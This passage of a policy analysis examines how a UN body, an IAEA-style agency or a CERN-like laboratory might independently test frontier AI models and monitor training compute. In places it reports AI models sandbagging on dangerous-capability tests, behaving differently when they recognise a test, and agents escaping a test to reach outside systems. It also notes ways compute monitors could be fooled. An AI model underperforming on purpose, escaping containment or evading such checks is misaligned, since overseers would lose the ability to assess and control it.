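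The Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, for money and help in kind. It gives no amounts and does not separate cash from other help, so an outsider cannot tell what a year of the Panel's work costs. That figure would be the obvious starting point for estimating the added cost of a testing team.

### What the Panel says about independent evaluation

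The Panel opens its review of the evidence with the difficulty of measuring AI. One problem it describes is that a model might detect a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly on it, because somebody told it to or on its own initiative. The Panel also warns that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are hard to evaluate, and that testing them one at a time cannot show what happens when many of them interact.

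The Panel describes three responses to these problems. One is to replace question papers with working environments in which a model has to carry out a task, like the simulated company network that UK AISI built. The Panel notes that these environments cost more to build than question papers, and that few organisations have invested enough to create them.

Another method is to look inside the model. Researchers can train a small program, called a classifier, on the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through it as it works) to predict whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them much deeper access than ordinary customers get. A UN tester that could only send prompts and read answers could not use this method.

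The Panel also wants measurement to continue after release, through incident reports and anonymised data on how people use the models. It argues that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. That is sensible, but it adds to the workload. The same model may power thousands of products, so a body with a small staff would have to choose a few to examine.

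The Panel describes the institutions that could independently assess capabilities and risks as "embryonic". It does not recommend that the UN build one, and its mandate would make such a recommendation difficult. It does mention two jobs that suit the UN and would not require it to run tests: coordinating standards and safety benchmarks for open models, and hosting a continuous dialogue between developers, governments and scientists.

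The Panel's thematic briefs are shorter than the annual report and, according to Oweke, go through less scientific scrutiny. The second brief, published on 22 November 2026, is mainly about how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the Panel advised countries to consider using existing systems, adapting open models or building narrow ones for particular tasks. The Panel added that frontier models need effective guardrails before and during deployment, which someone would have to test.

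The Panel has also stressed the value of testing models in local languages, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member from the University of Pretoria, said models do much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

### Whose evidence the Panel uses

Tucker and colleagues, the researchers at Umeå University in Sweden who questioned the Panel's independence, also object to its sources. They argue that the Panel criticises developers for assessing their own products, but bases its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their two examples are the benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. They say the Panel should have explained how it corrects for the source of its evidence.

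The Panel's reference list partly supports them. It includes the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's own reports on Mythos Preview and on an AI-run espionage campaign. The Panel gives two references for its statement that nobody outside the companies verifies their danger thresholds, both to Anthropic. But many of these citations are harmless, because a company's policy is the right source for what the policy contains, and developers are often the only people who can see how customers misuse their models.

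The objection is stronger for benchmark scores than for the doubling time, which comes from METR, a non-profit research group separate from the developers. The Panel's chart shows the "best published score" on each test without identifying who ran it. A developer might have chosen the prompts and allowed its model many attempts, while an outside group ran a rival model once. The Panel could answer much of the criticism with little effort by stating beside each score who ran the test, on which version of the model and with how many attempts.

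The Panel also relies on the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points about evaluation, including the lack of independent assessment. Bengio led that report and co-chairs the Panel. Because of this overlap, the two reports should not count as separate confirmation of each other, though the points may still be correct.

Gill took a more favourable view of the evidence, saying in a UN press release that the Panel's findings on who gains and loses from AI were now "independently verified". This is true only in a loose sense, because forty experts outside the UN's chain of command reviewed the research and broadly agreed on what it showed, but did not repeat the measurements. Verification usually means something stricter in testing, and a reader could easily think the UN had checked the companies' figures itself.

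In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects that the Panel's definition of AI describes systems that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who build them. He contrasts this with a line elsewhere in the Panel's report that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. If that line is right, testing a model would reveal only part of the danger. An evaluator would also need to know why the company built the model as it did and whom it allowed to use it, and would learn more about this from the company's records than from the model.

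### The Panel's independence

Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether governments could filter what the Panel publishes, as they do at the IPCC by approving the summary for policymakers line by line. The July report offers some reassurance. The Panel states that it had full discretion over the content, and each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

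The report has less information on money and personal interests, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. The Umeå researchers point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review them confidentially. They want the Panel to publish individual declarations, disclose the size and conditions of each donation, and set up a standing committee that can make members step aside from a topic. One of the researchers, Virginia Dignum, sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

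Oweke adds that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. Governments disagreed about much in the negotiations but widely agreed that the Panel should be free of these companies' influence. One argument for including such people is that few others know how developers build and test frontier models. Four of them are acceptable on a panel of 40 if their identities and past work are public. But on a testing team of ten, even one developer's employee could see a competitor's unreleased model, which no competitor would accept.

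In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an article for the British outlet Byline Times, that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it had assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is a significant concession for a body with "independent" in its name. The concession does not prove that a donor changed a finding. Tucker and colleagues had likewise said in July that the gaps they found were not evidence of capture.

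The same arrangement would do more damage to a testing body. Readers cannot easily check a test that uses secret questions on an unreleased model, the way they can check a literature review against its sources. They have to trust the people who ran the test, and they would have a reason to distrust them if a donor had a stake in the model's developer.

### The fund

Secretary-General António Guterres set out his plans for the fund in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). He divided countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where electricity and internet connections are unreliable and few people have AI skills, to tier 4, where countries train their own large models.

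The proposed Global Fund for AI would concentrate on tier 0 countries and, where appropriate, those in tier 1, which have begun to try AI in schools, clinics and farming. It would help each country reach a basic level of skills, compute, data and models, and write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

Guterres suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which would support a group of countries for two to four years. That works out at anywhere between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, a wider range than the Advisory Body had given. Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, and Guterres listed several other ways to raise it or stretch it further:

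- large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions;
- exchanges for cryptocurrencies and other digital assets could make similar donations;
- development banks could add loans to the fund's grants;
- donor countries could make binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and the fund could sell bonds against them to get the money early;
- creditor countries could cancel debts if the debtor spent an equivalent sum on AI.

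Some of this funding is uncertain, including the donation from platforms. At the highest rate, companies would have to put $2 trillion of transactions into the scheme to raise $1 billion, and they could decline to take part. Guterres compared the donation with the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the global health agency Unitaid since 2006, but governments impose that charge on passengers. The bonds have a better precedent in the Gavi vaccine alliance, which nearly doubled its funding in its first five years by borrowing against governments' pledges.

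A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other interested parties, including recipients' representatives, would guide the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. Guterres wanted to avoid "undue preponderance of commercial interests" and to make all contributions and decisions public. These rules are stricter than the Advisory Body's, although a company that gave enough money might still get a seat on the steering committee.

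None of the money is for testing models. The Advisory Body wanted its fund to pay for testing tools, but Guterres's list of basic needs does not include them. The closest item in his plan is training to help regulators and officials write sound rules. The independent panels would judge grant applications, and the evaluations he described would measure whether the fund's projects worked. The omission is understandable, since a country with an unreliable power supply has more urgent needs than hiring model testers.

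By November 2026 the target was at the top of the original range. According to the Berliner Zeitung, the hosts of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, sought initial pledges of about $3 billion, but their closing declaration named no donors and contained no firm financial commitments.

### The network of centres

Guterres had also invited governments to set up centres for exchange and cooperation and offer them to a UN-supported network. The network has done better than the fund. He told the Bridgetown summit that the network had 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

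The number of centres is a poor measure of what they can do, since governments offer them and their equipment and staff may vary a great deal. Sharing specialised AI chips among countries in the same region is still only a proposal. Guterres said at Bridgetown that he wanted to strengthen countries' capacity to test AI safety in their local contexts. If the centres take up this testing, the network could become the first part of the UN's AI work to produce its own test results. These would mostly concern how well models already on sale work in particular languages and places.

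### The Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

Governments settled for one policy dialogue a year instead of the two that the Advisory Body had proposed. The first was held on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the Panel published its report. Later sessions alternate between New York and Geneva, according to Fudan University. By Guterres's count, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in an AI debate. That is an achievement for the UN, which can bring in countries that smaller groups of governments leave out. But the Dialogue has no technical staff, and two days is barely enough for that many governments to state their views.

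The summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November, alongside the Panel's second meeting, dealt more directly with testing. Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested they could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for that oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

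Guterres did not propose that the UN do the testing. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions and would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. In Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, a Romanian report on the summit, Gill describes countries developing their own ways to evaluate and manage risks. Guterres also spoke of national approaches that work together. A government institute in one country might then test a frontier model and report its results in terms that other governments could understand.

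This would be quicker and cheaper than building a UN laboratory, but it would do much less for countries that have no testers. Gill himself pointed out that high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country that cannot staff one of those teams is unlikely to build an institute for testing frontier models soon. It would still have to rely on somebody else's results, though a common framework might give it a right to see them.

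### Where governments stand

The clearest disagreement so far has been over how much control governments should have. In negotiations over the Panel, the G77, the bloc of developing countries, wanted governments to give it some guidance on administration and governance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Oweke writes that the countries of the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. He was negotiating for the developing countries, so this is one side's account.

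Both positions make sense for a panel that writes reports, but the choice would be harder for a body that tests models. Developing countries would have good reason to want a say in which languages and risks it tested, since those tests would be much of what they gained from it. But if governments could influence the choice of tests, the countries where developers are based could try to keep their own companies' models from being tested. As a compromise, governments could propose risks, while the staff would choose the models and methods and control publication of the results.

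Some European governments have gone further than UN officials in calling for control of frontier models. The European Commission and 32 states have signed an appeal by Norway and Finland for such control. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a rule would put pressure on developers because the EU is a large market. But it would work through governments' control of their own markets, so the EU could use it to support its own testers as easily as to support a UN body.

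Barbados wants a similar power for small states. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that her government should be able to switch off an AI system it has bought, and that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. To enforce either demand, Barbados would need evidence of what the system had done, and it would help if somebody independent could examine the model. This supports a shared UN service more strongly than 193 national ones.

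The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and Gill expected Chinese experts to attend. But the Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either country had committed to the framework. It also cites an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recall that the United States and China stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives. In September 2026 President Donald Trump had brought US technology executives together to sign a voluntary safety code. A government that prefers its companies to regulate themselves has little reason to send their unreleased models to the UN.

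Guterres's term ends in December 2026, and he has said he will advise his successor to make AI a priority. Governments are due to discuss AI again at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Panel will present its next annual report there, and governments could discuss whether the Panel should do more than summarise other people's tests.

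## An agency modelled on the IAEA

Widening the Panel's mandate would be the easiest way to give the UN a role in testing. Creating a new international agency would be far more ambitious, and people who propose one often model it on the IAEA. The Advisory Body considered the comparison imperfect and deferred the idea of an agency in 2024, but in September 2026 a group of national leaders asked UN member states to reconsider it.

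### How nuclear inspection works

The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state that accepts safeguards agrees to let the agency verify its nuclear activities. The state then declares what nuclear material it holds and admits inspectors, who compare the declaration with what they find. They also take samples, which the agency's own laboratories and partner laboratories analyse.

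Suppose a state declares that a plant holds 500 kilograms of uranium, enriched only enough to fuel a power station. An inspector can weigh the uranium, and a laboratory can measure how enriched a sample is. If either figure differs from the declaration, the state has to explain why. Physicists know roughly how enriched uranium must be for a bomb, so other states can also use the laboratory's figure to judge how worried to be.

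*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the IAEA's inspection standard as "tamper-evident", meaning that interference may be possible but should leave traces an inspector can find. Even with that standard, governments needed decades to establish the international regime for nuclear energy, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

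Most of this work is verification, and even the laboratories' tests mainly check what a state has declared. By contrast, when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, it measured what the model could do and had no commitment to check the results against. A body that copied the IAEA closely would have little for its laboratory to do until states made commitments.

### What an AI agency would inspect

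Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency as one of four institutions that would support one another.

The first is national regulation. Governments would make companies give notice of very large training runs, report how they protect their models from theft, declare large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Later, regulators might have to approve a training run before it started, or decide after independent tests whether a company could release the model. The rules would apply above a set amount of training compute, initially 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Belfield accepts that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but points out that people often learn what a model can do only after it is trained.

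The agency would make these national systems consistent and monitor them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of the technology.

A Secure Chips Agreement, similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give states a reason to take part, because only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. The last institution, a partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, is closer to a shared laboratory.

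Belfield's agency would certify countries rather than models. National institutes would do much of the testing, and the agency would check that each country's rules worked. This arrangement would do little for a country with no testers, unless the agency also ran evaluations or an institute elsewhere ran them for that country.

Belfield sets out five phases for developing the agency. The first is evaluating frontier models, and the second is strengthening the network of national institutes. Governments would then develop safeguards at AI summits, start monitoring compliance with them, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. This reverses the order used in nuclear oversight, since testing would start well before inspectors had a right of entry. Governments have started the first two phases, but Ansari found in April 2026 that international proposals for controlling compute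 were still concepts or in early negotiations.

The national regulation that the agency would monitor has also weakened in the United States. When Belfield was writing, an executive order required developers to report large training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The federal process is now voluntary, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, although California and the EU impose binding duties. The agency would therefore have little US federal enforcement to certify.

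Other proposals would use an agency for different purposes. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wants a body that works somewhat like the IAEA but helps countries use open-weight models safely, partly through chips that can prove what software they are running. Ansari summarises several more:

- Ho and colleagues set out four models for international AI institutions, each with precedents in existing organisations.
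- Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", with a register of chips, licences and limits on how much computation a chip may perform.
- Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty on AI safety, under which states would verify one another's compliance.

Gomes, Belfield and Ramiah all give hardware a large part in verification. The hardware checks don't require a UN laboratory to measure a model's abilities, although Belfield would want those measurements too.

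### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal alongside the UN General Assembly. They cited recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards during tests and breaking into real computer systems. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests.

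The leaders want companies to develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", that give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity and "trusted evaluation". They also call on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, help make verification possible and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

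Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the leaders asked companies for testing and governments for trusted evaluation. The UN institution would "enable" verification, which could mean sending its own inspectors or only agreeing a method for others to use.

However, somebody would have to test models against these thresholds. If the institution had to call governments together once a model could take over a well-defended network, it would first have to learn that the model could, perhaps from the developer or a national institute. The Advisory Body left the same gap in its own thresholds two years earlier. Asking companies for "mandatory" testing is also odd, since only governments can make it mandatory.

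Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders of other countries could still sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The absence of the United States and China matters most because most frontier developers are based there. Without Britain, the appeal also lacked the support of a government with one of the most experienced testing institutes.

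The signatories did not create an agency, define a threshold or set up a testing regime. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day, including the idea of an institution. He also encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the UN's Scientific Panel.

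Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the ITU for technical standards and the IAEA for verification, according to Biometric Update. He acknowledged that countries do not trust one another, and suggested starting with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and with reports of incidents across borders. This order seems sensible, because laboratories can agree on how to report the number of attempts and the model version without a treaty or inspectors. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations on the convention.

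### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres took up part of this agenda at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. In the speech quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, he asked governments to develop his risk-management framework "within the next year". According to UN News, he asked them at the closing press conference to "begin discussions" on it, a much easier request to satisfy.

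He listed shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for every country to put these into practice. He did not list an agency, so the independent evaluators could be a UN laboratory, a group of national institutes or private firms that governments approve.

The summit had more than 250 participants but did not produce an agreement between states. The Berliner Zeitung describes the closing declaration as a political appeal by the two hosts and says it was unclear which governments would formally support it. The UN had said beforehand that the meeting was not meant to create uniform global rules.

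The General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. According to Biometric Update, the meeting is meant to build political support before the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Governments might use it to support negotiations on a framework or a convention, but they are unlikely to found an agency at an informal meeting.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, argues that negotiating a global agreement would waste years while companies carried on as before. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under European legislation and existing laws against computer attacks. International talks on autonomous weapons support his point about speed, since governments extended them again, until 2028, shortly before Bridgetown.

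Spielkamp's alternative would probably work faster against a company that had already broken the law. It would do less to identify a dangerous model before release, and it works only if the governments with power over the companies choose to use it. Those governments could also enforce their laws while negotiating over an agency, so his argument is a stronger case for domestic enforcement than against an agency.

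### What an inspector could count

Nuclear inspection works partly because there is something physical to inspect. Belfield argues that this is also true of frontier AI, since training the largest models requires huge buildings full of advanced chips, and that only 5 to 10 companies would need close attention. The AI chip supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Sensitive nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are each done by only 1 to 3 companies.

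An inspector might visit a data centre whose owner has declared 100,000 advanced chips. If the chips had unique identification numbers, as Belfield proposes, she could check a sample against an international register. She could also inspect the chips for tampering and read the electricity meters. With records of how busy the chips had been, she might conclude that they had run together for three months, long enough for a major training run.

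This evidence might reveal a training run that the company had failed to declare. But chips are harder to track than the size of a data centre suggests. Gomes cites a US prosecution of a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Export controls were already in force, so a register would need inspections and customs checks to catch such cases.

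Inspectors who count chips would also learn much more about how new frontier models are trained than about how existing ones are used. By 2025 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million public models, and people can run compressed versions of some of them on ordinary computers. Inspectors could not visit all those computers. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling stopped improving models, or if large data centres became less important because algorithms improved or training was spread across many sites.

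### What the chips would not reveal

The inspector's larger problem is that she cannot tell from the chips what the model can do. She could establish that a company had performed enough calculations to train a frontier model, but not whether the result could attack a corporate network or help someone make a weapon. The chips look the same after training as before, and the model's abilities are in its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Even with a copy of the parameters, she would have to run the model to learn what it can do.

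UK AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one took over a simulated network twice as often as the first. An inspector counting chips could not have predicted either result or learned which version the company was about to release.

Training compute roughly indicates a model's ability, which is why Belfield and several governments use it as a threshold. But the relationship changes as developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Gomes gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025 whose developer worked under US chip restrictions and claimed to rival leading models at a fraction of the cost. Thresholds can also cover too many models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. That figure is fixed, while the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months,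 according to Ansari.

In the nuclear system, inspectors send samples to a laboratory. The nearest equivalent for AI is giving the laboratory the model itself or a secure connection to it. But unlike a laboratory measuring uranium enrichment, an AI laboratory has to find ways to elicit the model's capabilities, and the model can recognise the test and behave differently. Two good laboratories may therefore disagree about the same model.

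A test run in a sealed laboratory could miss a risk that appears only when a company connects the model to the internet. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Biometric Update concludes from this and similar incidents that the risk depends on an agent's credentials, tools and network access as well as the model.

A visiting inspector would, however, be useful for checking security. She could check whether a supposedly isolated test had no route to the internet, who held the passwords, and whether one employee could copy the model's parameters. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Inspecting security would be quite close to nuclear inspection, and the agency would not need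 to judge what the model could do.

### How much control states have

A state that accepts nuclear safeguards can promise the IAEA access to sites on its territory. Private companies own most frontier models, but governments still have some power over access to them. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after someone reported a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days.

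If the government could cut off two frontier models, it could presumably also require a developer to admit testers, though it might need different legal powers. The equipment is also concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimates that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China about 15%. An agreement between those two governments would cover most of this computing power. If they refused, an agency would have few large sites to inspect, even if the other members wanted inspections.

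Governments know less about what the companies are doing than this power suggests. Ansari reports that compute rules in the EU and formerly in the United States relied on figures from the companies, and that UK AISI tests models by agreement with developers. None of the three had set up an independent technical way to check those figures. A government making a declaration to an AI agency would probably be passing on what a company had told it. In Belfield's plan, audits of data centres would eventually let it check for itself.

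Control is weakest once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because nobody can recall every copy. Users can then change the model with very little compute. Qi and colleagues, whose 2024 study Gomes cites, weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used the developer's own paid service, so the problem also affects models whose parameters are unpublished. A state could not declare all such changes because it would not know about them, and a threshold based on training compute would miss them.

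An agency would need access to an open-weight model before release, while one company still held the only authorised copies and could withhold it. Tests after release would still help governments and users prepare, but an adverse result could no longer stop the model from spreading.

### What states would gain

States need a reason to accept inspectors. Belfield proposes offering them access to advanced chips, which a government would lose if it failed to regulate its developers. That might persuade a country that wants to build data centres and must import all its chips. It offers much less to the United States, which already uses export controls to decide which countries can buy many of these chips.

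China has more to gain, since the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to it in 2022 and 2023. But the bargain would require the United States to sell China the chips it has been trying to withhold. American officials would have to believe that inspection made the sales safe, although an inspector counting the chips could not tell what the models trained on them could do. The United States might value knowing that China was not secretly training a dangerous model, but its representative rejected global governance of AI development at the UN Security Council in September 2026.

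Many developing countries want wider access to AI more than they want inspections. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly adopted a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The draft calls for better access to AI for developing countries and warns against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

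According to the Russian delegation, technology sharing was among the main Western objections. That is one side's account, and the sponsors, who included Belarus and North Korea, may have influenced some governments' votes as much as the text did. Still, an agency like the IAEA would have to offer countries some of the benefits of AI in return for their commitments, and the vote suggests that governments would disagree about how much to offer.

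Gomes points out that an agency could leave poorer countries worse off if it restricted open-weight models. Only 39 countries host public cloud-computing regions, and 30 of those host the specialised chips that AI needs. For the rest, downloading a model is one of the few ways to run AI under their own control. They would have good reason to oppose safeguards that removed this option unless they received affordable computing in return.

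An agency could also offer its members test results. A health ministry would benefit from knowing how a model behaves in the languages its patients speak, and the agency could tell it this without sending any chips. The results would probably appeal most to countries with no frontier developers, which would get them without having to admit inspectors. The United States and China would have to provide most of the access to models but would gain less, because they can already test models at home.

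### How ready the monitoring tools are

Belfield's supporters can reply that monitoring chips only needs to detect large training runs, not measure a model's abilities, because evaluators would then know which developer to approach. On this view, compute monitoring helps evaluators find models to test but does not replace the testing.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based mechanisms and rated how close each is to use. Five of them would help an agency see what companies are doing with their chips:

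| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | Misses companies' privately run machines |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now with cooperative providers | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
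| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large job | Near-term | A customer can split the job between providers |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is doing a lot of computing | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot by itself distinguish AI from other heavy computing |
| Meters built into chips | How many calculations a chip has performed | Needs research and development | No working prototypes |

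In research, the classification software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody was trying to fool it. It is unsuitable for inspections because a company hiding a forbidden training run could make the job look like something else or spread it over several providers.

Power monitoring is similarly less reliable for smaller training runs. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Belfield describes a possible data centre for 2030 that would draw 5 gigawatts, more than 30,000 times as much. An inspector could hardly miss a site that large, and infrared images might even reveal it from a distance, but the inspector could easily mistake a smaller training run for a climate simulation. No published study has measured how often power data would produce a false alarm.

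Meters inside chips would give stronger evidence. In one design, thousands of small circuits on each chip would count down an allowance of calculations and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. They would take up less than 1% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. A third, cheaper design would adapt counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers this one the easiest to cheat, because the counters were designed for finding faults and are accessible through the chip's control software.

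Ansari cites estimates that such meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to put into enough chips. If chip companies started at the end of 2026, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that countries may lose their chance in the meantime, because the plan depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all the advanced chips. If production spreads to more countries, some manufacturers could sell chips without meters.

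Belfield also describes a cheaper check, in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets and makes the check easier to accept. But the auditor would learn nothing about the model's abilities, so the agency would still have to ask the developer for access to test it.

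## A shared laboratory modelled on CERN

Inspecting chips does not show what a model can do, so other proposals start from an organisation in which states do research together. The usual example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states govern it under their own convention, and it is not a UN body. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, CERN's founders placed it in Switzerland in 1954 to keep it neutral and accessible to scientists from many countries.

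### How CERN pools money, people and machines

CERN's 25 member states pay according to their national income. CERN's *Scale of Contributions of the Member States for 2011* calculated each state's share by averaging its net national income over three years and converting it into Swiss francs. CERN's Council revised the arrangements in December 2025, and contributions still vary widely. CERN is asking its members for CHF 1.23 billion in 2026, of which Germany pays 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%. Estonia pays 0.17%, or about CHF 2 million. Ten associate members, including India, Brazil and Pakistan, add about CHF 44 million between them.

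This way of sharing costs would suit a testing laboratory. If the same states ran one for CHF 100 million a year, Estonia would pay about CHF 170,000, far less than its own institute would cost.

CERN had revenues of CHF 1.44 billion in 2025 and spent CHF 1.40 billion, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Members' contributions made up about 85% of the revenue. Large contributors have extra weight in some decisions. For example, the Finance Committee could recommend that report for approval only with a majority of the states voting and at least 51% of all contributions. The four largest contributors pay 58% of the total, so together they could have blocked the recommendation, although the Council then decides by a simple majority of states. A testing laboratory would have to prevent votes weighted by contribution from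 influencing which models it tests.

Many of the scientists who use CERN's machines work for universities elsewhere. At the end of 2025, nearly 3,700 doctoral students were taking part in its experiments, and its theory department alone received 995 short-term visitors that year. One planned experiment involves 42 institutes from 18 countries. CERN also takes summer students from non-member countries. A laboratory that worked this way could train evaluators from states with no institute of their own, and a UN body could send its staff there.

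CERN's accelerators are in one place because no member could afford a comparable set alone. For computing, CERN relies on a worldwide grid of centres that pledge capacity, and in 2025 it obtained another 30% from machines that happened to be available. CERN is therefore already partly distributed, but only for work that can be done remotely.

CERN's physicists produce the proton collisions they study. Nobody owns those collisions, and any member of the experiment can analyse them. A frontier model, however, is the property of the company that trained it, so twenty-five states could copy CERN's convention, budget and visitor programme exactly and still have no right to examine one.

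### Three ideas with one name

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of the organisation's form, function or purpose. Three categories are enough to compare what the proposals would do for testing: projects that build frontier models, laboratories that study and test them, and networks that lend compute.

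#### Building frontier models together

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a partnership with companies. They would begin with a pilot project, increase the investment if it went well, and later bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. Agreements with adversaries would come last. He estimates that the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. CERN's annual budget is at most around 1% of that investment.

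The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, goes much further. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside the question of whether governments would agree to this, and no government has adopted the plan.

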